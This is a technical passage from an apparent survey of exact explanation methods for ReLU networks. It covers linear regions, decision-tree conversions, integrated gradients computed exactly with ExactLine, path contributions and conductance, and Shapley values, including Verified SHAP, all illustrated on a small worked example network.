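Other methods arrange the regions as a decision tree, with a yes-or-no test on the input at each node. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) constructs a tree that gives the same output as a ReLU controller on every input. For the small network, the first two tests are whether x2 > x1 and whether x1 + x2 > 4. If both hold, the third test is whether x1 < 3. If only the second holds, the third test is whether x1 + x2 < 6. Otherwise there is no third test, because g is always on.

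A full tree can double in size with each hidden unit. RENTT, the algorithm Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoids this by building only the branches that the data reach. Its running time was roughly proportional to the number of hidden units raised to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method.

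The tree is exact only for inputs that follow a branch it contains. If an input has a new pattern, the original network is needed to supply the missing branch. OpenBox has the same limitation, which can matter in practice. In the largest network that Barua and colleagues trained to detect spam, the test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails.

Monke and colleagues say the trees are too complex to understand because each question combines many inputs, so they summarise each leaf by its coefficients and by each coefficient times the input's value. For the input (1, 4), these products are −2 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the constant is 5. Monke and colleagues call such numbers the ground truth and report that LIME and SHAP differ from them by up to about 10,000% on classification tasks.

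SHAP explains a change from an average prediction, while these numbers start from the constant in the region's map. The two can differ even when both are exact, so calling these numbers the ground truth is too strong. When Monke and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of x, SHAP's values differed from theirs by a constant 0.5, due entirely to the different starting points. They acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that the comparison may favour their own.

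### Searching for every region

To find regions that contain no data points, a method has to search the input space. The algorithm in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) adds one unit at a time. If the unit's boundary crosses a region, the algorithm splits the region and continues on both sides. Otherwise, it moves on to the next unit. In the small network, h1 and h2 produce four regions. The boundary of g misses the two where h2 is off and crosses the other two, which gives six. The algorithm never examines the two impossible patterns, and it can run the separate branches in parallel.

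With eight inputs and 64 random hidden units, this search found 8,396 regions. With 128 units it found 386,566, and the results give no count for 256. These totals are too small to cover the whole input space. Randomly placed boundaries almost never line up in a way that reduces the number of regions, so 64 of them would divide an eight-dimensional space into the maximum number, about 5.1 billion. The published counts presumably cover only part of the space.

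Given the same computing time as path enumeration, random sampling found almost all of the linear regions in networks with two inputs but only about 35% in networks with eight, because it tends to miss small regions. Counts based on a dataset can miss regions for the same reason.

Villani and Schoots search all activation patterns, using linear programming to discard those that no input can produce. They then use the remaining patterns to build a network with three hidden layers. The first layer tests which side of each boundary the input is on. The second has a unit for each region, which is zero when the input satisfies all of that region's conditions. The third computes every region's affine map and subtracts infinity times the matching unit from the second layer. This eliminates every map except the one for the region containing the input.

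The new network is shallow but wide. For the small network, which has five linear regions, the construction replaces 3 hidden units with 31. The infinite weights also rule out ordinary training, though the weights that hold the affine maps can still be trained.

The construction also fails on the boundaries between regions, where the input satisfies the conditions of both neighbouring regions and both maps contribute to the output. The baseline (0, 0) lies on such a boundary. Both maps give the correct value of 1 there, so the shallow network outputs 2. Boundaries have no volume, but a baseline of zeros can easily lie on one when units have no bias.

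| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Largest networks tested | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwrapping | Network and one activation pattern | Affine map for that pattern | No sizes reported | Does not find the patterns |
| Re3 | Network and each input | Affine map and list of active units | Hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 on tabular data | Nearly one region per image on raw pixels |
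| OpenBox | Network and training data | Affine map and polytope for each pattern met | Hidden layers of 4, 16 and 2, or of 8 and 2 with 784 inputs | New inputs may need new maps |
| RENTT | Network and data | Tree with the branches the data reach | Hidden layers of 64 and 32 in the attribution tests | Estimated 31 to 630 GB of memory at 10,000 hidden units |
| Region enumeration | Network weights | Every region searched | One layer of 128 units with eight inputs | No count for 256 units with eight inputs |
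| Shallow conversion | Network weights | Equivalent network with three hidden layers | About 100 seconds with 6 and 5 units in the first two of three hidden layers | Time grows exponentially with the number of units |

### How many regions trained networks have

Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than the bounds allow. Villani and Schoots cite a 2019 finding by Hanin and Rolnick that the number of activation patterns is generally small. One of Chu and colleagues' networks had two inputs and hidden layers of 4, 16 and 2 units, so its 22 gates could in principle form about 4.2 million patterns. Multiplying the maximums for each layer reduces this limit to 11 × 137 × 4 = 6,028. The 20,000 training points fell into only 266 regions.

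Training a network differently can reduce the number further. When Chu and colleagues required the weights to be sparse and non-negative, the count in this network fell to 41. In a network that distinguishes ankle boots from bags, it fell from 78 to 3 with no loss of test accuracy. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks used a single affine map for all the data, so a linear model could have replaced them.

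Barua and colleagues trained networks to predict diabetes from a health survey, and the larger networks divided the data more finely. With one hidden layer of 8 units, the training data fell into 14 regions, and the most common region held 67% of the test cases. With three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, the training data fell into 1,456 regions, and the most common held 5% of the test cases.

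These counts include only regions that contain data, so they can't exceed the number of examples. On handwritten digits, Barua and colleagues found between 9,921 and 9,996 such regions, nearly one for each image, though the total number of regions could be far higher. A list of the regions they found is about as long as a list of the images, and one region's map tells the reader almost nothing about other images. Using a convolutional network to first reduce each image to 128 features lowered the count to between 3,227 and 6,623, but the maps then described those features instead of pixels.

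Networks may also have few regions because of how people usually build and train them. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2025) presents a way to initialize networks with exponentially many regions and keep them during training, though the method's extension to functions of several inputs is preliminary.

An efficient general method for counting regions probably doesn't exist. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that the problem is NP-hard and #P-hard even with one hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is hard. These results concern the actual count for arbitrary weights, while the single-layer formula above gives only the maximum.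 Counting paths takes a single forward pass.

### When one map combines opposing paths

All inputs in a region receive the same explanation, which Chu and colleagues present as an advantage. In their tests on clothing images, about half the images had their nearest neighbour in the same region. For the rest, the explanation could change abruptly between the two, even though the output is continuous. In the small network, moving from (1, 2.5) to (1, 4) switches h2 on, and the slopes for x1 and x2 jump from (−1, 1) to (−2, 0).

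Lim and colleagues object to mixing evidence for opposite classifications, and argue that a subset of the hidden units gives a clearer and more consistent explanation than the region's full map. In the small network, the paths through h1 contribute x2 − x1 at both inputs, so their slopes stay at (−1, 1) when h2 switches on. The paths through h2 then contribute −(x1 + x2 − 4), which lowers the output. Separating the two groups of paths shows that x2 has two opposite effects, which cancel to zero in the combined map.

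But leaving out an active path makes the explanation inexact. If x2 rises from 4 to 4.5, the h1 part alone predicts a rise of 0.5 in the output, but the output stays at 3, as the region's map predicts. An explanation that omits one side of the cancellation therefore gives wrong predictions for small changes.

The omitted unit, h2, also affects whether the remaining paths are active. At (4, 5), h1 is still active, with a value of 1, but h2 is 5 and lowers g's pre-activation to −2. This closes g's gate, so the paths through h1 stop contributing, which an explanation without h2 cannot account for.

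Listing both groups separately, along with the remaining biases, is both clear and exact. Two groups are enough here because each first-layer unit has only one route to the output. In a deeper network, paths through the same unit can have opposing effects in later layers, so separating them completely may require listing each path individually.

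## Integrated gradients divided among paths

Path terms and region maps describe a network at one input or within one region. The change in y from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to 3 at (1, 4) involves more than one region, because h1 and h2 are off at the baseline and on at the input. Using only the slopes at (1, 4) gave a change of −2 instead of +2. Integrated gradients avoids this error by averaging the slopes along the integration line.

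### Definition and completeness

A point on the integration line is x′ + α(x − x′), where x′ is the baseline, x is the input and α runs from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradient of input i as

```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,   with α from 0 to 1
```

This is the distance the input moved times the average slope of the output with respect to that input.

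For a ReLU network, completeness has a short proof. Gates change at a finite number of points on the line. Between neighbouring points the network is affine, so the change in output is the sum, over the inputs, of each input's slope times the change in that input. Adding these output changes over all the segments gives the sum of the integrated gradients. It also gives f(x) − f(x′), because the output does not jump when a gate changes.

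The slopes must exist almost everywhere on the line itself, a condition that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) includes in its definition. A line that runs along a boundary between regions can violate this condition. In the small network, h1 is zero on the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Treating its gate as closed gives both inputs an attribution of zero, while treating it as open gives them −1 and 1. Both pairs sum to zero, which is the correct change in the output.

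Nearby inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can get very different attributions. At (1, 1.01) the integrated gradients are −1 and 1.01, while at (1, 0.99) both are zero, although the outputs differ by only 0.01. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which integrated gradients can be hypersensitive to the input in this way.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curves other than the straight line from baseline to input also preserve completeness. For example, if x1 moves first and x2 second, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 2. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest choice and gives equal attributions to inputs that play identical roles.

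They also claimed that only methods based on such curves satisfy a set of four axioms that includes completeness. The theorem they relied on comes from cost-sharing research and covers only functions that never decrease, but a network's output can decrease. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false if it refers to curves along which no input reverses direction, because methods based on curves that double back also satisfy the axioms. Adding an axiom that forbids negative attributions for functions that never decrease restores the result.

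### Finding every gate change on the line

The slopes are constant between gate changes, so the integral is a finite sum with one term per segment. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds the segments, and used it to compute integrated gradients exactly for the first time.

ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. Along the integration line, the weighted sum of a unit in the first hidden layer changes at a constant rate. If it is q at the baseline and r at the input, it reaches zero at

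```
α = −q / (r − q)
```

The algorithm calculates this for every unit in the layer, keeps the values between 0 and 1, and sorts them. Within each resulting segment, the layer's outputs also move in a straight line, so the same formula finds the next layer's crossing points, with q and r now measured at the segment's two ends.

In the small network, h1 goes from 0 to 3, so its only crossing is at the baseline itself. h2 goes from −4 to 1 and crosses zero at α = 4/5, which is the point (0.8, 3.2). In the second layer, g rises from 2 to 4.4 over the first segment and falls to 4 over the second, so it never reaches zero. The line has two segments:

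| Segment | Slopes for x1, x2 | Distances moved by x1, x2 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 0.8 | −1, 1 | 0.8, 3.2 | −0.8 | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| α from 0.8 to 1 | −2, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | | 1, 4 | **−1.2** | **+3.2** | **+2** |

The output rises to 3.4 and then falls to 3. Small changes in x2 have no effect near (1, 4), but x2 still gets a large positive attribution because it raises the output along the first 80% of the line.

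### Exact and sampled integrals

Most implementations estimate the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 points and recommend checking that the attributions approximately add up to the change in output.

More points do not always give a better estimate. In the small network, sampling at the end of each of five equal steps gives the exact values, −1.2 and 3.2, because one of the points falls where h2 switches on. Four steps give −1.25 and 3, and six give −1.33 and 2.67. Sotoudeh and Thakur found similar coincidences in larger networks, so they counted an estimate as accurate only if it stayed accurate as they took up to five more samples.

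They compared exact and sampled values on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a black image as the baseline. To reproduce normal practice, they first chose enough samples for the attributions to add up approximately. They then measured how many samples they needed to get within 5% of the exact values, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

| Network | Error in normal practice | Samples for 5% error, standard rule | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | Gradients for exact value |
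|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The errors of 24% to 45% occurred in attributions that had passed the recommended check. Errors in individual attributions can cancel out, so a nearly correct total does not show that each one is correct.

The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed fewer samples on average but did worse on some images. The exact calculation needed 28 to 63 times as many gradients as the trapezoidal rule. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact calculation for small networks. For larger ones, they suggest running ExactLine on a test set to find how many samples are enough.

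Finding the segments often takes seconds for networks with over 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took more than an hour, mainly because of very large max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each window. Computer arithmetic rounds the crossing points, so the results are exact only up to rounding error. *SyReNN* (2021), a later tool, computes integrated gradients from the same kind of finite sum.

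### How many gate changes to expect

For L hidden layers of n units, Sotoudeh and Thakur's upper bound on the number of segments grows as n^L, which is about 2 million for three layers of 128 units.

Typical networks have far fewer linear regions along a line. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that in a network with random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the segment's length and the total number of units, not exponentially with depth. With ordinary random weights, a unit's weighted sum does not rise and fall many times along the line, so each unit adds only a few boundaries on average.

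The proof covers networks before training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions while networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. They counted along lines through a black image and a randomly chosen training image. The number of regions along a line was close to the number of units before training. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value.

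These lines extend beyond both images, so the integration line between the images crosses no more regions than the full line does. For a digit network with three hidden layers of 128 units (384 in all), the integration line probably crosses a few hundred regions or fewer, so the exact integral is practical to compute.

A line is much easier to handle than the full input space. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) bounds the expected number of regions in the full space by a quantity that grows as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. That power is 784 for the digit images and 1 for a line.

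### The contribution of one network path

By the chain rule, each slope is the sum of the weight products of the active paths from that input. Putting this sum inside the integral and integrating each term separately gives the integrated path contribution:

```
C(p) = (x_i − x′_i) · W(p) · s(p)
```

W(p) is again the product of the weights along path p, and s(p) is the fraction of the integration line on which p is active. In the small network, the paths through h1 are active along the whole line, and those through h2 are active only along the last fifth.

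| Path | Distance moved | W(p) | s(p) | Integrated path contribution | Path term at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → g → y | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| x2 → h1 → g → y | 4 | 1 | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| x1 → h2 → g → y | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| x2 → h2 → g → y | 4 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −4 |
| **Total** | | | | **+2** | **−2** |

The integrated contributions add up to the change in output, with no share for bias paths because a bias has the same value at the baseline and at the input. Biases still affect the result by setting where gates change. For example, h2's bias of −4 keeps its gate closed until α = 0.8.

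When h2 switches on partway along the line, the terms that pass through it jump from zero to −0.8 for x1, −3.2 for x2 and +4 for the bias. These jumps cancel because a unit's weighted sum is zero at the moment it switches. Over the rest of the line, the terms for x1 and x2 change gradually to −1 and −4, while the bias term stays at 4. The integrated path contributions, −0.2 for x1 and −0.8 for x2, include only this gradual change.

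*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this way of dividing an integral among paths, to trace how a language model uses a singular or plural subject to choose the form of the verb. The output to be explained was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. The baseline was the same sentence with the subject's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) replaced by the midpoint between its singular and plural versions. This confined the explanation to the effect of grammatical number.

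Their model was a long short-term memory network, which multiplies unit outputs together. Its slopes change continuously along the line, so the simple formula with s(p) does not apply, and the integral must be estimated by sampling. Liu and colleagues call their version of the quantity Complete Path Contribution and state that it is mathematically equivalent to influence paths.

Integrated gradients gives the same attribution for any two networks that compute the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues require, because it uses only the function's slopes. Dividing an integrated gradient among paths loses this property, because path contributions also depend on how the network computes the function. For example, as x moves from 0 to 0.5 in Stock and Gribonval's two equivalent networks, both path contributions are zero in the first network, but they are +0.5 and −0.5 in the second.

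### Adding paths into edges, units and inputs

Liu and colleagues define the contribution of any part of a network as the sum of the contributions of the paths that pass through it. If several parts divide a set of paths among themselves, with no path left out or counted twice, their contributions therefore add up to the contribution of the whole set. Liu and colleagues call this hierarchical completeness.

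In a network whose connections run only from one layer to the next, every path from an input passes through exactly one unit in each hidden layer and one connection between each pair of neighbouring layers. Grouping the paths by input, by unit in any one layer, or by connection between two neighbouring layers therefore counts each path once, so the attributions in each grouping add up to the same change in output. If some connections skip a layer, the paths that bypass it need a group of their own.

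For the small network, the path contributions fit in a table whose rows add up to inputs and whose columns add up to units:

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x1 | −1 | −0.2 | **−1.2** |
| From x2 | +4 | −0.8 | **+3.2** |
| **Unit total** | **+3** | **−1** | **+2** |

The connections from h1 and h2 to g also contribute +3 and −1. Because g is the only unit in its layer, it contributes the full +2.

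The unit totals are called conductance. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defined conductance to improve on simpler measures of a unit's importance, and Liu and colleagues later extended the idea to other parts of a network. One simpler measure is the unit's output, which is never negative after a ReLU and so cannot show that h2 lowers y. Another is the unit's output times the slope of y with respect to it. For g at (1, 4) this product is 4, although the output rose by only 2 from the baseline.

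*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) gives an equivalent calculation that takes less computation. It applies integrated gradients to the unit itself, multiplying each change in the unit's output along the line by the slope of the network's output with respect to that unit. The output of h1 rises by 3 and y has a slope of 1 with respect to it, which gives +3. The output of h2 rises by 1 and y has a slope of −1 with respect to it, which gives −1.

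Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, treating each convolutional filter as one unit. On 100 images, they switched off important filters one at a time and measured the drop in the predicted class's score. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with these drops, compared with 0.92 for output times slope. They argue that the test favours output times slope because switching off one filter is much like taking a slope in one large step. Their explanation is plausible, but the test is still not evidence that conductance is the better measure.

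A second experiment gives conductance more support. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each measure to select a few filters and trained small classifiers on those filters alone. Across four tasks, classifiers using five filters reached 69% accuracy when the filters were chosen by conductance and 57% when they were chosen by output times slope. With 20 filters, the results were closer, at 88% and 84%.

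### Integration error in path contributions

Liu and colleagues estimate path contributions by sampling and say that a single path's contribution has no closed form. But for a ReLU network, the gate changes found by ExactLine determine s(p), so the exact value is a finite sum. Sotoudeh and Thakur had already suggested using ExactLine for conductance.

Liu and colleagues tested their sampling on the 16,384 paths that lead from one unit to the score for "3" in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units. They used 1,012 images of that digit. They had no exact values to compare with, so they treated the result from 512 integration steps as the reference.

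With 64 steps, the number used in the main analysis, errors in individual contributions were at least 100 times smaller than a typical contribution. On the vast majority of images, more than 90% of the strongest 10, 100 or 1,000 paths matched those in the reference. This agreement matters because the search for the strongest paths ranks them by their sampled contributions.

The total converged in fewer steps than the individual path contributions did. With 8 steps, the contributions added up to within 1% of the change in output. But at that setting, Liu and colleagues had to leave 179 images out of the ranking comparison because every path contribution was exactly zero. The sampled points had presumably missed the part of the line where the unit was on.

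Larger networks can need more steps. For a vision transformer classifying pill bottles, Liu and colleagues found that the average total was off by 1.8% with 128 steps and 0.2% with 512. In a much smaller model of a mouse retina, 32 steps brought the typical error down to about 0.02%.

### Sensitivity to the baseline

A different baseline also changes the path contributions. With (0, 4) as the small network's baseline, the output change to explain is −2. Both hidden units in the first layer are on along the new line, so the two paths from x1 contribute −1 each. The paths from x2 contribute nothing because x2 does not change, although one of them contributed +4 with the original baseline.

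The same thing happens to image pixels. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, black input pixels get zero attribution, even if the network recognises a blackbird by its colour. Every path that starts at such a pixel also gets zero. Proposed remedies include averaging the results over black and white baselines, or over many training images used as baselines.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero. A score near zero is not enough by itself. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scored zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. Sarpong and Commey list several other common choices, including the average input and a blurred copy of the image, and argue that studies should report the baseline along with the attribution.

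Liu and colleagues repeated their digit analysis with grey, white and average-image baselines instead of black. The total positive and total negative contributions changed little, though the net contribution of the unit they studied shifted slightly. The lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80% with those from the black baseline.

On a few images, almost every path changed sign with the grey or average-image baseline. In these cases the unit's activation at the image lay between its activations at the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other.

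For the one unit and one digit tested, the routes onward from the unit are fairly stable under different baselines. Each route combines the contributions of all 784 pixels, so this result does not establish that paths traced back to individual pixels are also stable. Switching from a black baseline to a white one means that the black background pixels now differ from the baseline, while any pure white pixels in the digit no longer do. Paths from background pixels, which contributed exactly zero before, can then have nonzero contributions, and paths from pure white pixels can lose theirs entirely.

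## Shapley values for inputs and for paths

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs away from the baseline together, while the Shapley value adds them one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. SHAP, the family of methods that applies it to machine learning, treats each input as a player and the model's output as the payoff.

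### The Shapley value of an input

Game theorists call a set of players a coalition. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in coalition S have their actual values and the others are absent. If an absent input takes the value 0, the small network has four coalitions:

| Inputs present | Point | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 1 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x2 | (0, 4) | 5 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 4) | 3 |

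The output stays at 1 if x1 joins first and falls from 5 to 3 if x1 joins after x2. These are the only two orders, so the Shapley value of x1 is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. For x2, the changes are +4 when it joins first and +2 when it joins second, so its value is +3.

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

```
φ_i =  Σ  |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]     over all coalitions S without i
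```

The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to the coalition S. The factor in front of it is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. In any one order, the marginal contributions add up to the whole change in output, so their averages over all orders do too, which makes Shapley values complete. Here the Shapley values −1 and +3 add up to the output change of 2.

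The integrated gradients, −1.2 and +3.2, also add up to 2. The two methods disagree because they use different parts of the rectangle that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four corners, while integrated gradients depend only on the slopes along the diagonal from the baseline to the input. The output of 5 at the corner (0, 4) is higher than any output on that diagonal, and it affects only the Shapley values.

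### What replaces an absent input

A network needs a number for every input, so we have to define what it means for an input to be absent. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three definitions. Baseline SHAP takes the absent values from one fixed reference input, as in the table above. Interventional SHAP (also called marginal SHAP) takes them from examples in a background dataset and averages the outputs. Conditional SHAP does the same but uses only examples that match the inputs that are present.

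Suppose the small network's data consist of two equally common examples, (0, 0) and (1, 4). The average output is 2, so the change to explain at (1, 4) is 1.

| Inputs present | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| x1 = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 = 4 | 4 | 3 |
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Shapley values of x1, x2** | **−0.5, +1.5** | **+0.5, +0.5** |

The two definitions give x1 Shapley values with different signs. In these data, x1 is 1 only when x2 is 4, so the conditional definition credits x1 with the information it provides about x2. The interventional definition does not account for this dependence and averages in the output at (0, 4), a point that never occurs in the data.

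*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. An input the model never uses always has an interventional value of zero, but its conditional value can be nonzero. The interventional definition is the more natural choice for explaining what a network computes, and widely used programs such as KernelSHAP usually calculate interventional values.

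### Shapley values from a linear region

For a linear model, an input's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition, so computing its Shapley value doesn't require averaging over coalitions. The Shapley value is the input's weight times the difference between the input's value and its baseline or, for interventional SHAP, its background mean.

Two papers apply this formula to ReLU networks, using the affine map of the region that contains the input. Villani and Schoots write that a list of regions and their maps gives exact SHAP values "almost instantly". Villani and McBurney write that such values are exact and take little computation.

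At (1, 4), the map is 5 − 2x1. With the zero baseline, the formula gives −2 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the Shapley values are −1 and +3. The formula fails here because the baseline lies in a different region.

Villani and Schoots require the background data to lie in the same region as the input, but that is not enough. Take (2, 2.5) as the baseline. All three gates are on there, as they are at (1, 4), and the output is 1. The coalitions also produce two mixed inputs, which take one coordinate from each point:

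| Inputs at their actual values | Point | Gates of h1, h2, g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 2.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x1 | (1, 2.5) | 1, 0, 1 | 2.5 |
| x2 | (2, 4) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 4) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

At (1, 2.5), h2 is off, so the Shapley values are 1.75 and 0.25, while the region formula gives 2 and 0. Integrated gradients also gives 2 and 0, because activation regions are convex and the whole integration line, which is the diagonal of the rectangle, stays inside this region. Convexity does not guarantee that the rectangle's other corners are in the region.

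The formula is therefore safe only if the input, the background data and every mixed input formed from them stay in one region. Villani and McBurney state this condition and add in an appendix that masking an input will probably lead to a different region most of the time. Their formula for the general case uses a separate affine map for each mixed input and again sums over all coalitions. This loses the computational advantage, since a forward pass on each mixed input would produce the same outputs with less work.

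Checking the condition takes much less computation than listing the mixed inputs. Each unit's weighted sum is affine within the region, so its smallest value over all mixed inputs comes from choosing, for each input coordinate, whichever of its two values makes the sum smaller. For h2, which is x1 + x2 − 4, the choices are 1 and 2.5, which give −0.5. This is negative, so h2 is off for at least one mixed input and the check fails. For a unit that is off in the region, the check uses the largest value instead.

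Every example in a background dataset has to pass this check. That is unlikely for networks like the digit classifiers described earlier, in which nearly every image was in a different region.

Decision trees avoid the problem. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold, so the tree's regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If two points lie in such a box, all their mixtures do too. Filom and colleagues prove that a tree model's interventional Shapley values are constant on each cell of a grid, and they say the regions' rectangular shape is crucial to their results. They also give a counterexample for ReLU networks, whose regions can have slanted sides. The network in their example is linear on each region, but its Shapley values are not.

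A single unit is enough to see how this happens. Let f = ReLU(x1 + x2), and let the background values of x2 be spread evenly between −1 and 1. With only x1 present, and x1 also between −1 and 1, the average output is

```
v({x1}) = (1 + x1)² / 4
```

The Shapley value of x1 includes half of this term, so it follows a curve even where the network is x1 + x2, and no weight times a distance can reproduce it. With a finite background dataset, the curve becomes piecewise linear and can bend at a different point for each background example.

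### Why exact values are hard to compute

The direct method runs a network with n inputs on each of the 2^n coalitions of those inputs. Unlike the number of paths, the number of coalitions does not depend on depth. Twenty inputs require about a million forward passes per baseline, and the 784 pixels of a digit image would require about 10^236.

Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline and interventional SHAP take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles used for regression. This holds even if the inputs depend on each other, as long as a hidden Markov model can describe the dependence. But conditional SHAP is NP-hard for the same models when the input distribution comes from a dataset.

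The hardness results for neural networks cover all three definitions, including baseline SHAP, the simplest. The networks covered include sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks. Some of the results hold even if the inputs are independent. The proofs assume that each input takes values from a finite set, and they concern the worst case as the problem grows.

A short argument shows why an ordinary ReLU network can be hard too. Take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", each of which needs at least one of its three conditions to hold. Add one more input, s, and build this network:

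```
f = ReLU( s − Σ ReLU(1 − number of conditions that hold in the clause) )     summing over clauses
```

When every input is 0 or 1, the inner ReLU is 1 for a clause that fails and 0 for a clause that holds. The network's output is therefore 1 if s is 1 and every clause holds, and 0 otherwise. We explain the all-ones input against a baseline of all zeros. Each coalition of the other inputs corresponds to a possible answer to the puzzle, and adding s raises the output by 1 if that answer is correct and leaves it unchanged otherwise. So the Shapley value of s is positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero if it has none.

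Deciding whether such logic puzzles have solutions is NP-complete. A method that computed exact Shapley values in polynomial time for every ReLU network with two hidden layers would also solve this problem in polynomial time. However, the argument relies on networks built from logic puzzles, which people rarely want to explain, and it doesn't show how hard the calculation is for trained networks.

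### Bounding the values with Verified SHAP

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) apply techniques from network verification to trained networks. Their algorithm calculates a lower and an upper bound for each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. It bounds the outputs of many coalitions at once, so it can finish without examining each one individually.

The algorithm starts with all coalitions in one group, in which every other input is undecided. It lets an undecided input take any value between its baseline and actual values, then works out the range of each unit layer by layer. To bound the marginal contribution of x2 in the small network, let x1 lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

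- With x2 at 4, h1 is between 3 and 4, h2 is between 0 and 1, g is between 4 and 6, and y is between 3 and 5.
- With x2 at 0, h1 and h2 are both zero after their ReLUs, so y is 1.

The contribution of x2 is therefore between 2 and 4 in every coalition, and so is its Shapley value. The same calculation for x1 gives a range of −5 to 3, although the actual contributions are 0 and −2. The range is so wide because simple interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately, which allows x2 to be 0 in one part of the calculation and 4 in another.

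If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm picks an undecided input and splits the group in two. In one new group that input is present, and in the other it is absent. Each group has a weight equal to the total Shapley weight of its coalitions:

```
weight = 1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ]
```

Here s is the number of decided inputs and r is the number of those that are present. Multiplying each group's lower bound by its weight and adding the results gives a lower bound on the Shapley value. The same calculation with the groups' upper bounds gives an upper bound.

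In the small network, one split leaves nothing undecided. Each of the two groups has a weight of ½. The contributions of x2 in the two groups are 4 and 2, so both of its bounds become 3. The contributions of x1 are 0 and −2, so both of its bounds become −1.

With two inputs, this amounts to listing every coalition. The algorithm saves work when a group's bounds meet while many inputs are still undecided. If 20 inputs are undecided, it avoids evaluating about a million coalitions separately. For a ReLU network, the bounds can meet once all the mixed inputs in a group share one affine map. The region formula needs the mixed inputs for all coalitions to share one map, whereas Verified SHAP needs this only within each group.

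Boetius and colleagues bound the output with linear functions of the inputs, which gives tighter bounds than intervals. On a sonar dataset with 60 inputs, the bounds were within 1.13% of the network's output on either side of their midpoint, compared with 28.77% for plain intervals under the same 400-second time limit. The algorithm also prioritizes splitting the groups that contribute most to the remaining gap.

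The table compares Verified SHAP with ExactSHAP, a program that enumerates all coalitions, on ten test examples from each dataset. Both used 100 background examples and one GPU with 48 GB of memory. Times are medians in seconds, with a limit of 600. A margin is half the distance between the bounds, as a percentage of the network's output.

| Dataset | Inputs | Units in hidden layers | ExactSHAP | 10% margin | 1% margin | Exact |
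|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | out of memory | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | out of memory | 127 | 132 | 133 |
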